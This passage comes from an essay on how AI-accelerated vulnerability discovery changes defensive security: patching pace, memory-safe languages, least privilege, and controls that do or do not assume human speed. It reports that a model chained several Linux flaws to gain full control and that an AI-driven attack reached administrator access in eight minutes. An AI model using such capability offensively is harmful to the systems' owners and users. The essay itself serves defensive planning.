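m / N
```

If the maker has fixed three of six flaws, the chance that an attacker's flaw is among them is 50 percent. If it has fixed three of 6,000, the chance is 0.05 percent. AI makes it conceivable to fix 3,000 of the 6,000, raising the chance back to 50 percent, but an attacker with a similar model could keep searching for the 3,000 that remain. When flaws are this plentiful, the maker has to remove nearly all of them or prevent whole classes of them.

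The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Firefox evidently contained far more flaws than earlier searches had suggested. But according to the Cloud Security Alliance, only three of the 271 warranted CVE records, so flaws may be common even if few are worth an attacker's effort. A better test of whether the supply of flaws is running out would be to search the same code again with a stronger model and see whether it mostly finds flaws already on the list.

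Prevention works in either case. Memory-safe languages would have prevented most of the 65 memory errors among Anthropic's 95 CVE records, and they also prevent most such errors that nobody has looked for. Mythos Preview still found a memory error in a virtual machine program written in a memory-safe language, in code that bypasses the language's checks to work directly with memory. But there are few such passages, so a reviewer can search them much more thoroughly than a whole program.

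### Controls that don't depend on patching speed

Defenders of the continuity view reply that good security never relied on patches arriving in time. Narrow permissions on the shop's login page limit the damage from a break-in whether or not a patch exists. Restrictions on outgoing connections can also protect an unpatched system. Public exploits for the flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, made the victim's server contact a machine that the attacker controlled, and the Cloud Security Alliance says that restricting outgoing connections blocked all of them.

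Anthropic recommends secure default settings, multi-factor login and thorough logs because they help "without depending on any single patch landing in time". The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute gave similar advice after its tests. Hamiel adds that most attackers don't need unknown flaws, since phishing and exploiting misconfigured systems cost less and still work.

The best evidence for this reply comes from tests of Mythos Preview, a model that found many memory flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely. Carlini and colleagues report that, even after several thousand scans, Linux's layered defences kept the model from exploiting any of them remotely. This failure is informative because Anthropic had little reason to play down its model's abilities.

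The model did better when it started with an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to take full control. This is a problem for least privilege, because the operating system enforces the limits on each account. If an attacker breaks into the login page and then takes control of the operating system, the page's narrow permissions no longer limit what the attacker can do.

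Layered defenses can lose much of their protection when each layer becomes easier to breach. Suppose an attacker must get through three independent layers and has a 10 percent chance at each. The chance of getting through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If AI raises the chance at each layer to 50 percent, the combined chance rises to one in eight, which is 125 times higher. Three layers are still much better than one, but the number of layers alone doesn't guarantee much protection.

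Carlini and colleagues therefore distinguish defences that create friction from those that impose a hard barrier. Friction makes an attack tedious, but a model can easily repeat tedious steps. Their classification is questionable because they count the random placement of the operating system in memory as a hard barrier, even though their model got past it by using an additional flaw. A parameterised query is a clearer example of a hard barrier, because the database treats what a user enters as data and never runs it as a command, however many times an attacker tries.

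| Control | Does it assume human pace? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly patching | Yes | An exploit may follow the patch within a day |
| Keeping a reported flaw secret for 90 days | Yes | An attacker's AI may find the same flaw in the meantime |
| Security tests every three months | Yes | Attackers can search continuously between tests |
| Staff who approve each response to an intrusion | Yes | The intruder may finish before they decide |
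| Parameterised queries | No | The number of attempts makes no difference |
| Passkeys | No | A fake website can't obtain a usable signature, however often it asks |
| Narrow permissions and divided networks | Mostly no | They limit damage at any speed, but the software that enforces them needs patches |

Logs belong on both sides of this division. Software records events instantly, but Capital One had logs and still overlooked a theft for almost four months. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an AI-based attack that reached administrator access in eight minutes. To stop an attack that fast, the shop would have to let software cut off a suspicious machine immediately and accept some mistaken blocks, the risk that worried banks in 2003. Long-term plans can also assume a human pace, as NIST's timetable did before AI found weaknesses in cryptography sooner than it allowed for.

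Williams's advice to do the established work with more discipline is therefore sound for keeping permissions narrow. But a monthly patch cycle, however disciplined, is too slow when an exploit takes a day to develop, and more discipline doesn't help the shop before a patch exists.

Faster attacks can force a company to choose between existing security requirements, though they don't add a new one. The Alliance asks companies to reconsider how much downtime they will accept for urgent repairs. Suppose a critical patch comes out on the shop's busiest day of the year. When attackers needed 60 days, the owner could wait for a quiet night to install it, keeping the website running and the customers' addresses safe. If attackers need only a few hours, he may have to take the website down that day to protect the addresses.
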